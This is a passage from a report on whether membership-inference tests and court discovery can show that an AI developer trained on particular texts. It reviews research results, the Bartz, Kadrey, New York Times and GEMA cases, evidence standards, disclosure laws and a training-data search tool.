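Much of the earlier success probably came from differences in subject and date, but the drop may overstate how much. The models' training data ran to late 2023, so OpenAI may have trained on intermediate versions that shared wording with both the old and new summaries. A model could then complete a "non-member" using wording it had seen in training. The harder set also still compares older text with newer text.

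On models with known training data, the coverage score was only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.54 on Pythia and 0.52 to 0.54 on OLMo. It did much better on TÜLU, a family of open models fine-tuned on example instructions, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85. But the TÜLU members came from instruction datasets that its developers had selected, and the non-members came from datasets they had rejected. Without a blind baseline, it is unclear how much of that result came from training.

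Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models resist membership inference better. Results on their harder set somewhat support this, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. On WikiMIA-24 the order is reversed, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Neither comparison is controlled well enough to establish a trend.

### Predictions that change with context

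*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested whole collections with a text-only method related to CoDeC, which asks the model for one token at a time. The tester takes 100 documents from a collection and chooses up to 16 positions in each. She gives the model the real text up to each position and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly. She then repeats the request with extracts from three similar documents placed before the text.

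The extra text should help a model that is new to the collection, by showing it the usual style and phrases. If the developer trained on the collection, the model already knows these, and the extra text is more likely to disturb a correct prediction. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{hurt}}}{n_{\text{hurt}}+n_{\text{helped}}}$$

In a patent from Pythia's training data, the extra text made 11 correct predictions wrong and corrected two others, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it made one correct prediction wrong and corrected ten others, for a score of 0.09.

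Only about one position in ten changes, so testing every position would waste most of the requests. The researchers test only positions where the preceding words also occur in the added extracts, which limits a test to 3,200 requests per collection.

The study tested the method on 11 open models with known training data and set each model's threshold using only results from the other models. The method detected 116 of 129 collections used in training and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that were not. The AUC was 0.952 for whole collections and 0.780 for single documents, so the method is much better suited to a large archive than to one essay. The verdicts are not independent, because the same few dozen collections recur across the models. Six of the nine false positives, for example, involved the same set of patents.

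The unseen collections were again newer than the training data, so Lau and colleagues tested how much of the result this date difference could explain. A blind classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.718 and detected no training sets at a false positive rate of 5%. They then removed the date difference by fine-tuning models on random selections from 16 newer collections, and the method still reached an AUC of 0.858.

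Another experiment used two sets of problems, one in mathematics and one in programming, that a text classifier could separate perfectly. The two sets scored nearly the same when the model was trained on both or neither, but training it on either set alone made that set score much higher. The score therefore responds to training and not just to differences between texts, at least after fine-tuning, which leaves a stronger trace than pre-training.

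This success did not carry over to commercial models. Lau and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with mathematics problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as controls. For Kimi and the two DeepSeek models, the collections most likely to be in the training data did not score clearly higher than the controls. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, scored 0.42 on old Wikipedia text and 0.48 on the Reddit posts. Its developers very probably trained it on Wikipedia, so the test most likely missed training data. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the added extracts change few predictions.

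The Claude results cannot be interpreted. Without added extracts, about 93% of replies addressed the tester as an assistant would, instead of continuing the document. Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on one set of mathematics problems, but that score came from three changed predictions in a single document. The researchers do not treat any of the Claude scores as evidence, and they say that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used particular data.

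### Four checks on each study

The same four checks bring out how differently the researchers tested their methods:

| Study | Are the comparison texts newer? | Blind baseline | Result on models with known training data | Could quotations or copies elsewhere explain a positive result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | Yes | None | None of their own; AUC about 0.50 in a later trial | Yes, especially for bestsellers |
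| Rosenblat and colleagues | Yes, only five books | None | None | Yes, though less easily for paywalled text |
| Hallinan and colleagues | Yes, including the newer versions in the harder set | None | AUC 0.52 to 0.54 after pre-training | Yes, for famous books and Wikipedia |
| Lau and colleagues | Yes, except in the randomized experiments | AUC 0.718 | AUC 0.952 for whole collections | They claim no positive result on a commercial model |

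The study with the best controls found nothing usable on commercial models. The studies that reported higher AUCs for OpenAI's models did not rule out publication date as the explanation. OpenAI may still have trained on the books, because all of these tests can miss texts that a developer used.

### What commercial interfaces still return

Most of the stronger tests need token probabilities, and access to these has narrowed. Duarte and colleagues could compute perplexity and Min-K% Prob for GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. From ChatGPT they could get only some probabilities for the model's own replies, and from Claude only text. When Rosenblat and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. These probabilities are enough for DE-COP, where the model replies with a single letter, but not for computing the loss on a passage the tester supplies.

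Lau and colleagues report that by 2026 major providers were increasingly restricting or disabling access to token probabilities. The loss, Min-K% Prob and the original form of dataset inference depend on these probabilities, so an author who wants to use these tests on a commercial model may need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

Text-only tests can also become unusable if a provider removes a feature they depend on. Lau and colleagues rely on "prefill", which lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model continues the text instead of answering it. In a trial on open data, the model's top prediction was the correct token about 73% of the time with prefill and under 2% when the same text was sent as a user message. Some providers have already withdrawn prefill for their newer models.

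## How training is proved in court

An author who sues can get evidence that researchers testing commercial models cannot. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents, sworn answers and testimony from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, may require a developer to show its opponent training data that it hides from the public. In the four rulings described here, two American and two German, no court had to infer training from a membership score, because the developer's own records showed the training or the developer did not dispute it.

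### Files, catalogues and internal messages

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes their evidence. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Most Books3 filenames identified the book, and Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of the other two collections with titles, authors and ISBNs, so the plaintiffs' expert could search for each book by name. The search found, for example, five copies of Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse*.

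A copy of a book in Anthropic's library did not prove that a model was trained on it, because engineers chose different parts of the collections for different models. One exhibit described training on at least two portions of LibGen and four of the Pirate Library Mirror. The most direct evidence was a spreadsheet of the data that went into each model. Anthropic handed it over, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Judge Alsup ruled.

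The judge counted the missing information against Anthropic rather than the authors, because Anthropic had asked for an early ruling that its copying was fair use, and a developer that relies on fair use has to prove it. He found that at least one work by each author had gone through every stage, including training. He reached this finding through the burden of proof, where an accuser might otherwise want a statistical test.

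The outcome also depended on how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books, which no membership test can detect. Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had pirated copies of *The Good Nurse* and had also bought and scanned a printed one. Both contain nearly the same words, so a model's probabilities could not show which copy the company had trained on, or that it had kept a pirated book without training on it.

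In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models, and Meta did not dispute that it had trained on their books. According to the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of books whose copyrights the plaintiffs held. In an internal message, one employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and Meta decided to train on LibGen in spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg.

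Experts for both sides also tested whether Llama would reproduce the books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out training data and never got more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests, using the Llama model most prone to reproducing text. Meta had trained its models not to repeat such material. The tests concerned whether Llama could substitute for the books, and the judge concluded it could not. He ruled for Meta on fair use, mainly because the authors offered no evidence that Llama's output would flood the market for their books.

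If Meta had denied training on the books, those tests would have been much weaker evidence for the authors than Meta's download records. Yet Llama 3.1 70B could recite almost all of the first Harry Potter book, as described earlier. The results probably differ because of which books and models the experts tested and how they prompted the models.

### Newspaper articles and song lyrics

*The New York Times* relied much more on model output when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the beginning of an article, continued it almost word for word. The newspaper also cited OpenAI's published descriptions of the data behind earlier models. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the passages seemed to come from old articles that had spread to many other websites, and that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The claim about other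 websites raises the problem of near-copies. It casts doubt on where OpenAI got the articles, but much less on whether it trained on their text.

During discovery, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on secured computers. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. Inspecting the data is the most direct way to settle whether a text is in it, but few individual authors could pay for such a search.

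In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats the presence of the lyrics in the training data as undisputed. OpenAI's defence even relied on their source, arguing that each lyric came from a website that had not barred CCBot, the crawler of the nonprofit Common Crawl.

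The parties disagreed about whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics after training. GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and switched off web search in the customized chatbots they used. The answers were recognisably the lyrics, with some changes. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and telling the customized chatbots that they were experts on song lyrics.

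OpenAI submitted a 13-part riddle to show that a user can steer a model into producing lyrics. The model had to give another way of saying "without breath" in one part and the result of six times six in another. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because its lawyers had got much longer passages without steering the model this way. They also ruled out coincidence, given the length and complexity of the lyrics.

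The judges briefly mentioned a statistical alternative for cases where the training data is unknown. They wrote that researchers can use entropy and perplexity to measure a model's certainty about its output, and that memorized text produces high certainty. They did not need this method and did not discuss its error rate. Their description is an incomplete guide for later cases because a model can also be very certain of a cliché or a standard legal notice without having memorized any particular document. An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

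GEMA's later case against the music generator Suno followed a similar pattern. LG München I (2026) lists as undisputed that Suno's training data included the six songs at issue and that Suno had copied them from YouTube. For one song, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the same prompt 176 times, and GEMA acknowledged that it had submitted the output that showed the infringement most clearly. This selection would be a serious problem if the output had to prove training, because the best of 176 attempts will resemble the original more closely than a typical one.

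| Case | Evidence that the developer trained on the works | Role of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Internal documents, library catalogues and answers in discovery; the judge counted gaps against Anthropic | None; the authors alleged no infringing output |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta did not dispute it; download records identified the books | To test whether Llama could replace the books |
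| The New York Times v. OpenAI | Output, published descriptions of the data, and inspection in discovery | Evidence both of training and of a separate infringement |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | OpenAI did not dispute it | To prove that the models had memorized the lyrics |

These cases may make training look easier to prove than it usually is. The contents of Books3 and LibGen were well known, and the plaintiffs had the money or the backing to get through discovery. An author whose essays were collected in an ordinary web crawl may not get that far. To reach discovery in an American federal court, she first needs a complaint that states a plausible claim. A membership test could help her show that her claim is plausible, but even at this stage, a test that would flag almost any well-written essay should not count.

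### What an American judge would ask of the expert

An expert who presented a membership score in an American federal court would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, has enough facts behind it, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several things for judges to consider:

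- whether anyone can test the method, and whether someone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Membership inference does well on the first two criteria, testing and publication. Researchers have tested it many times on open models and published the results, although many of those results count against it. It does badly on the third, the error rate, because an outsider cannot put a limit on the false positive rate for one ordinary text and one closed model. There are also no agreed standards. Papers on dataset inference use different thresholds, and two research groups reached different results with the same synthetic method. On acceptance, some researchers in the field say the method cannot prove training.

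A judge weighs these factors, so a method does not have to pass all of them. A judge could admit a dataset inference test and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination, particularly if the expert had used a well-matched held-out set and fixed the threshold in advance. A test based on a random canary would have a much better chance of being admitted, because its error rate can be calculated from how the author randomly chose the canary. An expert who reported a long extracted passage could also explain why coincidence is unlikely without relying on a disputed score.

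Rule 702 also limits how the expert may describe a result. Because a news article can have near-copies, a positive test might support the statement that the developer trained on some version of the article, but not a statement about where the developer got it.

Once the evidence is admitted, the court must still decide whether it proves the claim. In an American civil trial, the plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. The German standard is higher. Civil judges there must be personally convinced and have no reasonable doubt, though they need not exclude every doubt. A statistical result that barely meets the American standard might therefore fail in a German court.

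### A likelihood ratio in an invented case

A court can weigh a test result with the same kind of likelihood ratio that LiRA uses. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{trained})}{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{not trained})}$$

In a hypothetical case, a novelist suspects that a developer trained a model on her book. The court puts the chance at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, based on emails about the developer's book collection. An expert then runs a test that flags 40% of models trained on such a book and 5% of models that were not, and it flags the developer's model. The likelihood ratio is 40/5, or 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 24 to 7, so the chance that the developer trained on her book rises to 77%.

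The test's 5% significance level is how often it would flag a developer that had not used the book. The chance that this developer is innocent, given the test result and the emails, is 23%. If there had been no emails and the court had started with a 5% chance that the developer had used the book, the same test result would leave a 70% chance of innocence.

If the comparison texts were a poor match and the test actually flags 20% of innocent developers, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.

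| Chance of training before the test | After a positive result, if the false positive rate is 5% | After a positive result, if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 77% | 46% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

In the middle row, whether the novelist meets the American standard depends on whether the comparison was sound, but the expert would report the same significance level either way. In the bottom row, a membership score adds little because the court has already seen a download log with the book's title in it.

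A negative result would help the developer only a little. The test comes back negative for 60% of models trained on the book and 95% of models that weren't, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 60/95, or 0.63. It would lower the probability that the model was trained on the book from 30% to 21%.

An expert also cannot multiply the likelihood ratios from five membership scores. All five scores come from the same token probabilities, and most of them rise or fall together when a text is easy to predict, so multiplying them would count much of the same evidence several times. Similarly, if the court raised the starting figure because the model seemed to know the novel well, that figure already reflects part of the test result, which would then be counted twice.

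### Disclosure duties and presumptions

Lawmakers could make such tests less important by requiring developers to publish what they trained on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text, which for most companies means the top 10% of domains.

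The template does not require a list of individual works. A newspaper could find its own domain in a summary, which would be strong evidence that the developer had used at least some of its articles. A novelist would more likely find only the name of a dataset, which she can search if it is public. If the summary gives only a general description of a private collection, that raises the starting probability that her book was used but does not prove it.

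Other proposals would shift the burden of proof toward AI providers. French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 under which a court would presume that a provider had used a protected work if some sign from the system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible. In the European Parliament, Axel Voss, who was drafting its position on copyright and generative AI, proposed in 2025 that use be presumed when a provider fails to meet its transparency duties.

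Under the French bill, a dataset inference result too weak to prove training might still make it plausible, and the developer would then have to show that it had not used the work. Only the developer has the data, so it is in a better position to settle the question. But the wrong comparison texts can produce a very low p-value for almost any collection. If judges accepted badly controlled tests as a sufficient sign that a work was used, an innocent developer would have to disprove many false accusations. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on what courts required as a sign.

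In the United States, Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025. The bill would let a copyright owner obtain a subpoena from a federal court clerk for records that identify the works a developer trained on. The owner would have to declare a good-faith belief that the developer had used their work. If the developer did not comply, the court would presume that it had made copies unless it proved otherwise. A membership test could be one reason for the owner's belief, but the owner would no longer need the test after receiving the records.

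### Searching the training data

An investigator who has the training data can search it for the text directly. This is difficult because a developer's copy of a book chapter, for example, may have broken words, missing headings or different punctuation, and may sit in the middle of an unrelated web page. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program meant to handle such changes.

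The program first makes an index of the collection. It converts every run of four words in a document into a number, called a fingerprint. To save space, it keeps only the smallest fingerprint in each window of six consecutive ones, together with its position. Two texts that share nine words in a row will still have at least one fingerprint in common.

Two long texts about the same subject will share some fingerprints by chance, so the program also checks how the matches line up. If a suspect passage starts at character 1,000 of the author's file and at character 51,000 of a document in the collection, every fingerprint in the passage will be about 50,000 characters further along in the document. For stock phrases that appear in both texts, this distance will vary from phrase to phrase. The program looks for chains of nearby matches whose distance changes by no more than ten characters, ignores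 chains with fewer than five fingerprints, and uses the length of the longest chain as its score.

Olsen and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, arXiv papers and 50.7 million English web texts. For each collection, they made 1,000 texts that each contained a lightly damaged extract, about half a page long, surrounded by unrelated material. They made another 1,000 by shuffling and paraphrasing documents until no shared passage longer than a sentence or two remained. The program distinguished the two kinds with AUCs of 0.998, 0.991 and 0.999. Counting shared fingerprints alone gave AUCs of 0.868, 0.335 and 0.907. A search of the web texts took less than half a second.

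These AUCs are not directly comparable with those of membership tests, because the researchers created both kinds of text artificially and tuned the program on examples made in the same way. When they set the threshold to find 99% of the extracts from arXiv papers, the program wrongly matched about 20 of the 1,000 paraphrased papers. But unlike a membership test, it can display the matching passage next to the author's text, so a judge can see whether the match is real.

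A match still proves only that the text is in the collection. As in *Bartz*, someone has to show from training logs or a record of the data mix that the developer trained the model on that part of the collection. A search may fail only because the developer handed over a later or filtered version. Commercial training sets are many times larger than the collections in this test, although researchers have already searched all of OLMo 2's training data with a different tool.

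Inference from the model therefore matters mainly when the training data is lost, withheld or untrustworthy. For example, court papers made public in 2024 in the Authors Guild's case showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. When a developer withholds data that it still has, a judge can order it to produce the data or, as Judge Alsup did, hold the missing data against the developer.

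If the author suspects that the developer removed her book from the training data before handing it over, a membership test would have better conditions than usual, because the expert would have thousands of texts known to be in the training data. The expert could use them to measure how often the test detects texts like hers, but would still need comparable texts that the developer had certainly left out. The false positive rate for her particular book would remain unknown. If the model can recite a long passage that appears nowhere in the produced data, that would be a stronger reason to question whether the data is complete.
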